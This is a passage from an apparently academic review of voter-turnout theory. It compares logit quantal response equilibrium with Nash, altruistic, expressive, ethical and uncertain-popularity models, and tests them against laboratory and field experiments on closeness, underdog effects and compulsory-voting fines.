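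Mistaken votes and mistaken abstentions cancel only if the cutoff is in the middle of the range of costs, at 27.5 points. In the 51-voter toss-up it is about 13 points, so three quarters of voters have costs above it and should abstain. Many more people can therefore vote by mistake than abstain by mistake, and turnout rises. If everyone else played the Nash equilibrium, noise would raise a minority voter's turnout from 24 to 31 per cent. But other people make the same errors, so more of them vote, each vote is slightly less likely to matter, and equilibrium turnout is 30 per cent.

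In the three-voter election the larger party's Nash cutoff is 35 points. Most of its members should vote, so their errors are mainly abstentions, and the party's predicted turnout falls from 64 per cent in Nash equilibrium to 62 per cent in logit equilibrium. The lone voter on the other side also has a cutoff above the middle of the range, so noise by itself would lower her turnout slightly. But the larger party's abstentions make her vote more likely to be pivotal, and her equilibrium turnout rises from 54 to 55 per cent. Observed turnout deviated from Nash in the same directions, slightly above it for the lone voter and well below it for the larger party. A theory in which people like voting could not easily explain why the larger party voted too little.

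Noise raises predicted turnout above the Nash equilibrium, as observed, but accounts for only about half of the excess. With 27 voters, average turnout was 34 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the Nash equilibrium and 31 per cent in logit QRE. With 51 voters, turnout was 33 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in the Nash equilibrium and 27 per cent in logit QRE. A lower λ, which means noisier choices, would close more of the gap. When Merlo and Palfrey later re-estimated the model without using the costs that voters had drawn, they obtained a λ of about 4 and came within about a point of average turnout at every electorate size. But the individual choices, together with the voters' costs, support the higher estimate of λ = 7.

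Logit QRE also underpredicts the underdog effect. Noise pulls both parties towards the same turnout, so at λ = 7 the smaller party's turnout is never more than about three percentage points above the larger party's in the elections with nine or more voters. The observed lead was ten points in the 27-voter landslides, where Nash equilibrium predicts four, and six points in the 51-voter landslides, where logit QRE predicts about one. Nash equilibrium is closer to the data on this effect, although it also underpredicts it.

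### Asking voters for their cutoffs

Kuo and Wang ran the nine-voter game again with 108 students at National Taiwan University and made the underdog effect their main subject. They kept Levine and Palfrey's payoffs and costs but used the strategy method to collect choices. In each round, before learning their cost, participants entered the highest cost at which they would vote, and the computer then voted or abstained for them. This method lets a researcher see a participant's whole plan, and it prevents participants from choosing to vote at a high cost but abstain at a low one in the same round.

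Each of the 12 groups played 50 toss-ups and 50 landslides. To check whether people understood the unfamiliar task, Kuo and Wang gave some groups a quiz and others a quiz and a practice session with ordinary voting. Neither changed the average cutoffs significantly.

The competition and underdog effects both appeared, but turnout was much higher than in Levine and Palfrey's sessions.

| Turnout, % | Smaller party, landslide | Larger party, landslide | Smaller party, toss-up | Larger party, toss-up |
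|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Palfrey | 44 | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Kuo and Wang | 51.5 | 41.7 | 59.4 | 52.0 |
| Nash | 41.3 | 37.4 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Logit QRE, λ = 5.98 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| Logit QRE, λ = 7.12, with underdog utility | 52.1 | 41.8 | 55.8 | 47.8 |

Kuo and Wang's estimate of λ, 5.98, is a little lower than Levine and Palfrey's, which means more noise. Even so, the model raises predicted turnout by less than three percentage points in any cell. More noise would not help much, because it can only pull predicted turnout towards one half, and three of the four observed rates are above that.

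A noisy voter in this game votes more than half the time on average only if her cutoff is above the middle of the cost range, which requires a pivotal probability above 55 per cent. At the turnout Kuo and Wang observed in toss-ups, a minority voter's pivotal probability was only about 51 per cent. Her best cutoff was therefore about 26 points, but the average minority cutoff was 32.

This suggested to them that minority voters valued beating or tying the larger party for more than the money. Those voters' average cutoffs would have been right if a pivotal vote had been worth about 63 points to them instead of its monetary value of 50. The same calculation for the majority gives 54 to 55 points, much closer to the monetary value.

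Kuo and Wang then added this extra utility to logit QRE and estimated both parameters together. They estimated the extra utility at 16.71 points, which makes a pivotal vote in the smaller party worth nearly 67 points. Their estimate of λ, 7.12, is almost the same as Levine and Palfrey's. The majority gets no extra utility in this model, but it still votes more because the additional minority votes make majority votes more likely to be pivotal.

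The richer model fits the data much better. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement, is 282, and a value of about 4 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The statistic overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats thousands of decisions by 108 people as independent, but only an enormous correction would erase a difference this large. The richer model still underpredicts the larger party's turnout in toss-up elections by four points.

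The strategy method also shows how participants changed their plans from round to round. A participant's cutoff was about 3.5 points higher if they had been pivotal the last time they were in the same party. Being pivotal two times ago in that party added 2.7 points, and three times ago 1.9. Kuo and Wang also related each cutoff to how often the participant had been pivotal so far. Going from never to always raised the cutoff by about 16 points. The increase would be 50 points for someone who took that record as the true probability of being pivotal and cared only about money.

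People therefore responded to pivotal events in the direction that rational voting theory predicts, but too weakly. Logit QRE cannot explain such responses, since its players already know the correct probabilities and have nothing to learn from the last election. Average cutoffs also moved away from the Nash equilibrium values with experience, rising by nearly two points over 50 rounds.

After winning or tying as the minority, participants raised their next minority cutoff by 4.4 points, while a win or tie as the majority had no effect. Kuo and Wang take this as further evidence that people enjoy an upset. Alternatively, an upset could persuade minority voters that they can win, changing their beliefs rather than their preferences.

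Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares wins and ties with predictions for wins alone. They report that the smaller party won or tied in 38 per cent of landslides and 60 per cent of toss-ups, against Nash predictions of 15 and 27 per cent for an outright win. The Nash predictions for a win or a tie are 37 and 52 per cent. The landslide results therefore matched the Nash prediction almost exactly, and only the toss-ups produced noticeably more upsets than predicted.

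It is not clear why students in Taipei voted so much more than Levine and Palfrey's participants in Los Angeles. The strategy method may be part of the reason, but turnout was also above the Nash level in the four practice sessions with ordinary voting, where the underdog and competition effects were not statistically significant. Kuo and Wang mention that Taiwan has an enthusiastic political culture, with turnout of 74 to 82 per cent in presidential elections, and that some people may care about their group's earnings as well as their own. They argue that neither explains why the same person reacts to winning in the minority but not in the majority.

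### Polls and larger electorates

Voters in the games of Levine and Palfrey and of Kuo and Wang knew how many people were on each side. Großer and Schram, in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, varied whether voters knew this. In each electorate of 12, they put three people in each party and assigned the other six by coin toss, so the split could be anything from 6–6 to 9–3. Participants in some sessions learned the exact split before deciding whether to vote, as if from a perfect opinion poll, while those in other sessions knew only how likely each split was.

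Polls raised turnout on average, and turnout was higher in closer elections when voters knew the split. According to Palfrey, logit QRE explains many of these results well. He also notes that the increase from polls came entirely from elections with a 6–6 split. Everyone voting is a second symmetric Nash equilibrium in those elections, so voters may have moved towards it when they learned that the sides were equal.

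In *What makes voters turn out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues found a result that is much harder to reconcile with the model. Participants were more likely to vote the larger the lead they predicted for their own side, so polls raised turnout among the expected majority and produced more landslides. In logit QRE, a voter who expects a comfortable win has less reason to vote, because her vote is less likely to matter. Mistaken beliefs alone would not explain this discrepancy, since it appears even when turnout is compared with the participants' own predictions.

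The largest of these tests, *Costly voting* (Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta, 2019), supports the same conclusion. It had 1,200 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It used a real-effort design, in which participants had to do actual work to vote instead of being assigned a cost in points. Electorates had 30 or 300 members, and elections were either close or lopsided. Each participant took part in only one of the four combinations.

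The results matched several predictions of the rational voting model. People whose time was worth more were less likely to vote. When the election was lopsided, turnout was lower in the larger electorate than in the smaller one. Within the larger electorate, turnout was higher when the election was close than when it was lopsided. But in the lopsided election with 300 voters, the majority turned out at a higher rate than the minority, the reverse of the underdog effect.

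Logit QRE cannot produce this reversal at any λ if voting costs in the two parties come from the same distribution. If the majority did vote at the higher rate, it would nearly always win by a wide margin, and in the rare close elections it would usually be slightly ahead. A minority vote can turn a one-vote deficit into a tie, but an extra majority vote does nothing when the majority is already ahead. Minority votes would therefore be more likely to affect the outcome, so under the logit rule the minority would vote at the higher rate, which contradicts the assumption.

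Faravelli and colleagues explain the reversal by supposing that people get a small non-monetary benefit when they vote and their party wins. A voter in a large majority is almost sure to get this benefit, while a voter in a small minority almost never does. This is nearly the opposite of Kuo and Wang's underdog utility, which only the minority receives.

Both motives could be real, because they depend differently on the size of the electorate. Kuo and Wang's extra utility counts only when a vote is pivotal, so it matters a good deal among nine voters and hardly at all among 300. The benefit of having voted for the winner does not shrink as the electorate grows. If both motives are real, the smaller party should turn out more in small elections and the larger party in large ones. Levine and Palfrey's minority still turned out more in landslides with 51 voters, so the change would come somewhere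 between 51 and 300. The reversal could instead be due to other differences between the experiments, which varied in their participants, the kind of cost and the number of rounds.

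## From the laboratory to mass elections

The largest experiment had 300 voters. Elections for governor or president have millions, and the chance that any one vote is pivotal is close to zero. In Nash equilibrium, only people who lose next to nothing by voting then vote. Logit QRE makes a different prediction, which can be derived in a few lines.

### Turnout when single votes stop mattering

In logit QRE, a voter with cost c votes with probability

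1 / (1 + exp(λ(c − G))),

where G is the expected gain from voting, equal to half the pivotal probability times the value of winning. G is never negative, so this probability is always at least 1/(1 + exp(λc)), and the number of votes cast keeps growing as the electorate grows. More votes make a tie less likely, so G shrinks towards zero and each person's probability of voting falls to

1 / (1 + exp(λc)).

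If λ = 7 and the value of winning is 1, a person votes half the time when voting costs nothing, 33 per cent of the time when it costs 0.1, 11 per cent when it costs 0.3 and 2 per cent when it costs 0.55.

Turnout is the average of these probabilities over all voters. If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and C, the integral of 1/(1 + exp(λc)) from 0 to C is ln(2/(1 + exp(−λC)))/λ. Dividing by C gives

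turnout = ln(2 / (1 + exp(−λC))) / (λC).

In Levine and Palfrey's experiment, winning was worth 100 points more than losing and voting costs ran up to 55 points, so C = 0.55. They concluded that logit QRE can account for significant turnout in very large elections. With their estimate of λ = 7, λC is 3.85 and that turnout is 17.5 per cent. Merlo and Palfrey's estimates, λ = 4.05 and C = 0.573, imply noisier choices and turnout of 26 per cent.

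The table shows how turnout in Levine and Palfrey's game approaches the limit. The figures for 51 voters are the predictions for their experiment, and the others are approximate calculations for the same costs and λ.

| Voters | Nash, toss-up, % | Logit QRE, toss-up, % | Logit QRE, landslide, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

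Noise adds only six points with 51 voters, but with a million it accounts for nearly all the turnout there is.

The figure of 17.5 per cent depends only on λC, which measures how large voting costs are relative to the noise. Turnout would be 1.8 per cent if costs were ten times as large relative to the noise, and 45 per cent if they were a tenth as large. Laboratory costs are points, and nobody has measured how they compare with the cost of a trip to a polling station. Because the model can fit any turnout between zero and one half by choosing λC, a turnout of 40 per cent in a real election is no evidence for it unless λC is determined independently.

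The formula has three consequences that are easier to test than the level of turnout. Turnout stays above zero however large the electorate becomes. It stays below one half if everyone's net cost of voting (c minus D, where D is the benefit from the act of voting itself) is positive. Because G has dropped out, turnout no longer depends on how close the race is or how much people care who wins.

### Turnout above zero and above one half

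Turnout collapses in the Nash equilibrium of a large election. Morris Fiorina called this "The paradox that ate rational choice theory", a phrase Palfrey (2005) quotes in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*. Logit QRE avoids the collapse without assuming that voters feel a duty to vote.

Positive turnout does not show that errors are the cause, however. Margolis (2008), in *QRE, NSNX and the Paradox of Voting*, objects that people who balance self-interest against social motives, which he calls NSNX motivation, could behave much like the noisy players of QRE. In his account such people have two sets of preferences, whereas QRE players have ordinary preferences and fail to maximize them. Where both explanations predict that turnout departs from Nash equilibrium in the same direction, a better fit than Nash does not favor either one. Margolis proposes to separate them by varying the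 parameters of an experiment.

Many real elections have turnout far above one half. *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt, 2015) uses the example of the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, in which nearly 85 per cent of the electorate voted.

High turnout puts a lower limit on how many people must want to vote for its own sake. In the large-electorate limit, people with a positive net cost vote less than half the time. Even if everyone else always votes, a turnout of T requires at least 2T − 1 of the electorate to have a net cost of zero or less. For Scotland that is about 70 per cent of the electorate, compared with 85 per cent without noise, when nobody with a positive net cost would vote. Noise therefore reduces the number of Scots whose voting needs another explanation by less than a fifth at best.

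At λ = 7 the reduction disappears. If costs are uniform between 0 and 0.55, a turnout of 85 per cent requires a D of about 0.58, which is larger than the highest cost. Everyone would then rather vote than stay home, and every error would be an abstention, so noise would explain the 15 per cent of Scots who stayed home and D would explain the 85 per cent who voted. Even a turnout of one half requires a D of 0.275, equal to the average cost.

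A different noise distribution would not raise the ceiling, because an indifferent person votes half the time under identically distributed payoff shocks of any shape. Goeree and Holt remark that people who enjoy voting, or whom others press to vote, may have a very low or even negative net cost of voting. A negative net cost would remove the ceiling, but D could then once again explain any turnout unless it is measured independently of turnout.

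### Fines and the cost of voting

Once G has vanished, turnout depends only on net costs and noise, so a payment to voters or a fine for abstaining should still raise turnout in an election of millions. With Merlo and Palfrey's estimates, a payment worth 13 per cent of the value of winning would raise turnout in the limit from 26 to 36 per cent. They calculate almost exactly the same effect for this payment in their laboratory electorates of 9 to 51 voters.

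Voting is compulsory in Peru, and abstainers owe a fine. Gonzales, León-Ciliotta and Martínez (2018), in *How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?*, studied changes in the size of the fine and found that a smaller fine lowers turnout. People in a mass election therefore respond to the cost of abstaining, as logit QRE predicts, but any theory in which people weigh costs predicts the same, including one that adds a sense of duty.

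Another of their findings is harder to fit. Exempting people from compulsory voting affects turnout five times as much as abolishing the whole fine. If people cared only about money, the two changes should have the same effect, since either way they would pay nothing for staying home. Gonzales and colleagues infer that the non-monetary side of compulsory voting matters most. In the model, the legal obligation changes D. They also find that many voters are poorly informed about changes in the fine, so their estimates understate how people would respond to a fine they knew about.

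Differences in voting costs between parties matter too. In the laboratory, when one party's supporters vote less, the chance that a rival's vote is pivotal changes, which in turn affects everyone's turnout. In the large-electorate limit this feedback disappears, and a party whose supporters find voting harder loses votes. If λ = 7 and costs run up to 0.55 for one party's supporters and up to 0.40 for the other's, the first group votes at a rate of 17.5 per cent and the second at about 22.6 per cent. The first party would then lose even if 55 per cent of the public supported it.

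Recent American data suggest that such differences exist. Berry, Cox and Haile (2025), in *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, combined the turnout records of all registered voters from 2016 to 2020 with precinct results for the House of Representatives. They fitted a model in the tradition of Downs that allows voters and contests to differ in many ways. Voters with high perceived costs tended to favor Democrats, as did voters on the margin between voting and abstaining in most districts. These estimates of who finds voting costly assume that some version of the calculus of voting is right, so they do not help decide whether noise or duty better explains turnout.

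### Closeness and stakes

In the table above, turnout is higher in a toss-up than in a landslide by seven points with 51 voters, three points with 1,000 and less than a tenth of a point with a million. A single value of λ therefore implies that people respond to closeness in the laboratory but hardly at all in a mass election.

Most data from real elections seem to contradict this. Benny Geys's 2006 review of 83 studies concluded that turnout is higher when the population is smaller and the race closer. But *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) lists other ways in which close races differ. Campaigns spend more, parties contact more voters, candidates appear more often and newspapers give the race more space. People find close races more interesting to talk about, and friends may press each other to vote. Each of these could raise turnout among people who never think about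 the chance of a tie.

Small local elections have less of this. A 2008 study by Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro used such elections, Texas referenda on liquor sales. They fitted a pivotal-voter model, in which people vote only to affect the result, and an expressive model, in which people also like the act of voting. According to Merlo and Palfrey's summary, the pivotal-voter model predicted turnout quite well but predicted closer results than the referenda produced.

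If people vote only to affect the outcome and make no errors, they vote in large numbers only when a tie is plausible. Suppose that 1,000 people vote. If each is equally likely to be on either side, the typical gap between the sides is about 32 votes. If one side instead expects to win by 100 votes, or ten percentage points, a tie is about 150 times less likely than if the sides were evenly matched, and almost nobody has enough reason to vote. A model without errors can therefore produce high turnout or a lopsided result, but not easily both.

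Logit QRE avoids this difficulty because some people vote regardless of the margin they expect. The expressive model also loosens the link between turnout and closeness, and it did better than the pivotal-voter model in Texas. In an earlier paper, Coate and Conlin got the best results of all with an ethical model, in which people follow the voting rule that would be best for their side if everyone on it followed the rule. Merlo and Palfrey found that the same kind of model failed badly on laboratory data, so the ranking of the theories depends on where they are tested.

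Gerber and colleagues dealt with the confounds by changing what individual voters believed about the race. In October 2010 they surveyed registered voters in 13 states that were about to elect a governor. Participants first estimated the result and the chances that the margin would be under 100 votes and under 1,000 votes. Each participant then saw a real, recent poll from their state. Half saw the closest poll and half saw the least close one. The average lead was 2.3 points in the close polls and 16.3 points in the others. Participants then repeated their estimates, and after the election the researchers checked official records to see who had voted.

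The 6,705 people who completed the survey had very inflated ideas of how often elections are close.

| Margin of victory | Median estimate of the chance, % | Share of 835 contested elections for governor since 1950, % |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 votes | 10 | 0.1 |
| Under 1,000 votes | 20 | 1 |

Among people with a master's degree or doctorate, the median estimates were still 5 and 10 per cent. People who saw the close poll raised their estimate of the chance of a margin under 100 votes by 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the median. This made no difference to turnout, which was 71.9 per cent among those who saw the close poll and 72.1 per cent among those who saw the other. The close poll also did not change the voting intentions people reported immediately after seeing it.

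Since a sample of this size could miss a small effect, Gerber and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 by mailing postcards with poll results to about 80,000 households. They followed 1.38 million voters, including people who received no postcard. The close poll again had no significant effect on turnout compared with the other poll, and the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points. Combining both experiments, they conclude that beliefs about closeness account for at most 13 per cent of the relationship between closeness and turnout in real elections.

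Logit QRE passes this test easily because it predicts almost no effect on turnout. Gerber and colleagues estimate that a voter has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal in a race decided by fewer than 100 votes. The close poll therefore raised the perceived pivotal probability by about 1 in 4,000. With λ = 7 and costs of up to 0.55, that would raise turnout by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which no experiment could detect. The experiment is a stronger test of theories in which winning is worth thousands of times the cost of voting, because a tiny change in the odds then matters.

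Logit QRE assumes that players know the true choice probabilities, but these voters overestimated the chance of a very close election a hundredfold. In large electorates this error has little effect on predicted turnout, because even the exaggerated chance is small. The model can therefore describe turnout accurately while getting voters' beliefs wrong.

Other field experiments support the findings of Gerber and colleagues. Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler studied a special election for a seat in the Massachusetts legislature, held because the previous vote had ended in a tie. They telephoned voters to tell them about the tie and say that the new race would probably be close too. The message had no effect on turnout among the 936 people they reached, except perhaps those who usually vote, although closeness should have mattered in that district if it mattered anywhere. In an earlier experiment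 by Alan Gerber and Donald Green, reminding people that a handful of votes decides some election every year worked no better than other messages.

Two other studies, by contrast, found patterns consistent with voters caring about being pivotal. Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared regions that voted before and after exit polls became known, and Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared regions whose newspapers gave different amounts of poll coverage. Gerber and colleagues reply that parties may also react to the polls, that newspapers may print more polls where readers are already more interested, and that pressure from neighbours could magnify a small effect. A test of individual beliefs needs to change one voter's information without changing the neighbours' information, and neither study did this.

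Evidence on stakes is cruder, but it counts against the large-electorate limit. American turnout is higher in presidential years, which Palfrey and Rosenthal treated as evidence against a fixed sense of duty. Logit QRE with fixed costs and a fixed λ has just as much trouble explaining this. In the limit, the value of winning no longer affects the decision to vote, so the difference must come from something else that changes with the office, such as a larger campaign that makes voting easier or abstaining more embarrassing. Such an effect is plausible, but the model does not predict it.

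### Votes that stay pivotal because popularity is uncertain

Myatt's theory still assumes that voters care about the result and choose without error, but it changes the assumption about what they know. In most models, each person supports a candidate with a known probability, independently of everyone else. Voters in a large electorate can then predict the result almost perfectly. The chance of a tie falls exponentially as the electorate grows, unless the expected numbers of votes for the two sides are exactly equal.

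Myatt assumes instead that nobody knows how popular the candidates are. The chance of a tie then falls only in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate, because many margins are possible and a tie is about as likely as any other result near it. Evren's *Altruism and Voting* (2012) finds the same rate of decline in a model where the share of altruists among each candidate's supporters is unknown.

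Myatt illustrates the theory with a region of 100,000 citizens, 75,000 of whom are eligible to vote. An opinion poll gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 62 per cent for the leader's support. Each voter is willing to vote for a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the result. Turnout in the only equilibrium is then more than 50 per cent, in line with Myatt's rule of thumb:

turnout ≈ (benefit of winning / cost of voting) / (population × width of the interval).

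Here that is 2,500 / (100,000 × 0.05), or one half.

A tie is realistic even when the leader has at least 57 per cent support, because the underdog's supporters vote at a higher rate. A person's own preference is a clue to what other people prefer, so the underdog's supporters think the race is closer than the leader's supporters do. When everyone has the same cost and benefit of voting, the difference in turnout exactly offsets the leader's expected advantage. If overall turnout is 50 per cent, about 42 per cent of the leader's supporters vote and about 62 per cent of the underdog's.

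The odds can be checked roughly. With 37,500 votes cast, five percentage points of uncertainty about the shares means the margin could lie anywhere in a range of about 3,750 votes. Margins near the middle of the range are the most likely, and each has a probability of about 1 in 2,400. If everyone knew instead that the leader had exactly 59.5 per cent support, and both sides voted at the same rate, the chance of a tie would be less than 1 in 10^300.

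As the electorate grows, people must be willing to vote for a smaller chance of changing the result. For half of a population of five million to vote, people must accept a chance of 1 in 125,000. If voting costs $5, that means valuing the result at $625,000, which is far more than most people stand to gain personally. Myatt argues that a slight concern for others is enough. Someone who thinks the better candidate would be worth $250 a year to every citizen for five years, and who gives other people's gains one ten-thousandth of the weight of their own, would value the result at $625,000.

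This theory explains high turnout and the effect of stakes better than logit QRE does. It allows turnout above one half, and doubling the value of winning doubles predicted turnout until nearly everyone votes. This fits well with the Scottish referendum, which could have ended a union of three centuries. But the theory requires voters to value the result at thousands of times the cost of voting, while the average cost in Levine and Palfrey's experiment was more than a quarter of the value of winning. With laboratory costs, adding uncertain popularity to logit QRE would barely change predicted turnout, since a 1 in 2,400 chance of deciding the result would raise it by less than 0.05 percentage points.

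The closeness experiments count against the simplest version of Myatt's model. When everyone has the same cost and benefit and only some people vote, each person must be indifferent between voting and staying home. Raising one person's perceived chance of deciding the election by a quarter should then make that person vote, yet the close polls did not raise turnout. Myatt also allows costs to differ between people, so fewer of them are close to indifferent. Even so, 28 per cent of the 2010 sample stayed home, and a higher perceived chance of deciding the election should have led at least some of them to vote.

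Evidence is also mixed on whether the underdog's supporters offset their disadvantage by voting at higher rates. The smaller parties in Levine and Palfrey's experiment did vote at higher rates, but in Faravelli and colleagues' lopsided election with 300 voters, the majority voted at the higher rate. Participants in that election knew the size of each side, so it tests the underdog effect without the uncertainty about popularity from which Myatt derives it.

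## Altruism, duty, beliefs and learning as rival accounts of turnout

Myatt's theory produces high turnout only if voters value the result at thousands of times the cost of voting, and few people would personally gain that much. But people might vote partly for the sake of others. They might also vote out of duty, because they overestimate how much a single vote matters, or because voting has worked out well for them before. Logit QRE includes none of these reasons, but each could explain some of the turnout that noise does not explain.

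### Altruism

If nobody knows how popular the candidates are, a vote is about one-tenth as likely to decide an election with ten million voters as an election with one million. But the result also affects ten times as many people, so for a voter who cares about all of them, the expected benefit of voting stays about the same. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan built a model on this idea in 2007, but they assumed how fast the chance of deciding an election shrinks as the electorate grows. Evren's *Altruism and Voting* derives that rate from the voters' equilibrium behavior.

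Each citizen in Evren's model prefers one of two candidates and is either selfish or altruistic. Selfish citizens abstain. An altruist believes that her candidate's victory would be worth u to every citizen, including those who oppose it, and she gives each other citizen's gains a weight ψ relative to her own. If there are n other citizens, and her vote changes the winner with probability P, her expected gain from voting is

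P × u × (1 + ψn).

She votes if this is more than her cost. Nobody knows what share of each candidate's supporters is altruistic, so the margin is unpredictable and P falls only in inverse proportion to n. Pn therefore settles at a positive number as the electorate grows, and so does turnout.

Suppose that the candidates are equally popular, that the share of altruists on each side is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and that each citizen's cost of voting is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $20. An altruist expects the better candidate to be worth $1,000 to each citizen and values a stranger's dollar at a quarter of a cent. With a million citizens, her vote has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of changing the winner. Her own expected gain from voting is 0.4 cents, but the expected gain to everyone else is $4,000, which she values at $10. She therefore votes if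 her cost is below $10, which is true of half the altruists. Altruists make up half the electorate on average, so average turnout is a quarter. With ten million citizens, her chance of changing the winner is ten times smaller, but the expected gain to the others is still $4,000, so turnout is the same.

Altruism alone would not explain turnout in large elections. If everyone knows the share of altruists, and it is the same among both candidates' supporters, turnout falls to zero as the electorate grows whenever one candidate is more popular, because the chance of a tie shrinks exponentially while the number of people who benefit grows only in proportion to the electorate. The only exception is when the candidates are equally popular, and then every altruist votes once the electorate is large enough.

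Evren's model also reproduces the competition and underdog effects, and turnout rises with the importance of the election. The underdog effect arises because the race is close only if the smaller party has a larger share of altruists, and an altruist in that party can take her own altruism as some evidence that it does. If 60 per cent of citizens prefer one candidate and costs are uniformly distributed, the minority's altruists vote at a rate about 22 per cent higher than the majority's. The expected vote is then 55 to 45 instead of 60 to 40.

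The altruists in the example would, oddly, pay $2.5 million to change the winner for certain, because that is what a million strangers' gains are worth to them. Evren therefore offers a second reading, in which the formula describes what a person thinks she ought to do and she gets some satisfaction from doing it. If that satisfaction exceeds the highest possible cost of voting, she votes exactly when the altruist would, but she need not be willing to give up a fortune for strangers. On this reading the model is a theory of duty in which the formula determines when the duty applies.

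On either reading, an altruist's decision whether to vote depends on her chance of changing the winner. The finding that close polls did not raise turnout is therefore as hard to reconcile with Evren's account as with Myatt's.

James Fowler, and later Fowler and Cindy Kam, measured generosity with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. People who gave more were also more likely to take part in elections. This correlation supports the idea that voters care about other people, but generous people may also feel a stronger duty to vote, so it does not distinguish Evren's mechanism from duty.

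### Expressive and ethical voting

The benefit from expressive voting is the D term in the calculus of voting. If it were the only motive, turnout would be the same in small and large elections, in close and lopsided ones, and for both parties. Merlo and Palfrey note that the laboratory data immediately reject this prediction. They therefore model voters who receive an expressive benefit and also care about affecting the result.

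Ethical voting is an attempt to explain where the duty to vote comes from. John Harsanyi argued in 1980 that an ethical person follows the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. In elections, each voter applies this idea to the supporters of their own candidate. They work out which cost cutoff would be best for the whole group if every supporter used it, counting both the chance of winning and the total cost of voting. They then vote if their own cost is below that cutoff.

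This rule implies far more voting than self-interest does. Suppose a party has N members, winning is worth 1 to each, and a higher cutoff makes each member one percentage point more likely to vote. The party gets N/100 more votes on average, and each extra vote is worth half the pivotal probability to every member. Each member's expected cost rises by one hundredth of the cutoff. Raising the cutoff therefore benefits the party until it reaches N times half the pivotal probability, which is N times the selfish cutoff. In the toss-up elections with 51 voters in Levine and Palfrey's experiment, the smaller party had 25 members, and the pivotal probability at the observed turnout was about 0.23. The ethical cutoff would then be 2.9, above the highest possible cost of 0.55, so everyone in the party should have voted under this rule.

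*A Theory of Participation in Elections* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) applies the idea to electorates so large that no vote is ever pivotal. Ethical people work out whether people like them ought to vote, and they vote if the satisfaction of doing so exceeds the cost. Turnout is high, and it still responds to costs, closeness and stakes because these change which rule is best. As in Evren's model, nobody knows how many people on each side are ethical. Evren shows that when the supporters of each candidate are similar enough, the two theories make the same predictions for very large electorates, apart from a difference in how the election's importance is measured.

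Grillo objects that when a candidate's supporters differ in how strongly they feel, the ethical model implies that the strength of their feelings has no effect on who votes. Every vote counts the same, so a party keeps its supporters' total voting costs lowest by sending those with the lowest individual costs, whether they are fervent or lukewarm. Real turnout does depend on how much people care. Grillo instead proposes a Kantian voter, who chooses the rule that would be best for herself if everyone acted on it. *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth* (Alger and Laslier, 2021) explores a related morality as an explanation of turnout.

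### Recovering a cost that the experimenter knows

Theories with so many adjustable motives can usually fit any turnout, so Merlo and Palfrey looked for a harder test. They estimated four models on 1,500 of Levine and Palfrey's elections, with 9, 27 or 51 voters each and 30,900 decisions in total, without using the known voting costs. They assumed only that costs were uniformly distributed from zero to some ceiling, and they estimated that ceiling along with each model's other parameters. A model that describes the voters correctly should recover the true ceiling, which was 0.55 of the value of winning.

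All four models include logit noise. In the instrumental model, which is the logit QRE of the earlier sections, people care only about their own money. In the altruistic model, each person also gives some weight to the payoffs of every other member of the party. The expressive model adds a fixed benefit from voting. In these three models, the noise affects the choice between voting and abstaining. In the ethical model, it affects the choice of a cutoff rule, so cutoffs that are better for the party are more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be.

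| Model | Estimated cost ceiling (true value 0.55) | Standard error | λ | Estimate of the extra motive | Payment needed to raise turnout by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.573 | 0.017 | 4.05 | none | 0.13 |
| Altruistic | 0.590 | 0.021 | 3.96 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Expressive | 0.837 | 0.295 | 4.77 | 0.132 | 0.13 |
| Ethical | 5.904 | 0.220 | not comparable | none | 1.43 |

Average turnout does not distinguish the models, since each comes within two percentage points of it at every electorate size. But the ethical model fits this well only with an estimated voting cost about ten times the true one, a difference of 24 standard errors. At the true costs, it predicts that nearly everybody votes in most of the elections. The individual decisions are also about a hundred million times less probable under the ethical model than under the instrumental one, if they are treated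 as independent.

The altruism weight has a standard error of 0.004, as large as the estimate, and the expressive benefit has one of 0.146, slightly larger than the estimate. Neither is significantly different from zero, and neither significantly improves the fit. The expressive model's ceiling is within one standard error of the true value only because that error is so large. A higher cost of voting and a higher benefit from voting have nearly opposite effects on turnout, so they cannot be estimated separately from these data. The data do identify the average cost less the benefit, which is 0.287 of the value of winning in both the instrumental and the expressive estimates. The true average cost was 0.275, so an expressive benefit is not needed to explain turnout.

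That conclusion depends on the low λ of about 4, which fits the excess turnout but implies more noise than the voters' individual choices support. The exercise therefore shows that the other motives add little once λ is free to adjust, but not that they were absent.

The last column shows the payment per voter that would raise turnout by ten points. It is 13 per cent of the value of winning in the first three models and 143 per cent in the ethical model. A payment of 143 per cent would push every voter's net cost below zero, and nearly everyone would vote. A government that relied on the ethical model would therefore far overshoot its target and spend eleven times as much as necessary on each voter.

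### Duty and altruism outside the laboratory

The neutral wording and constantly reshuffled parties in Levine and Palfrey's experiment make the game easy to interpret, but they also remove most of what the rival theories are about. Subjects have little reason to feel loyal to a party that will soon be reshuffled. An estimate of D near zero mainly confirms that the experimenters succeeded in removing duty, and does not measure D in a presidential election.

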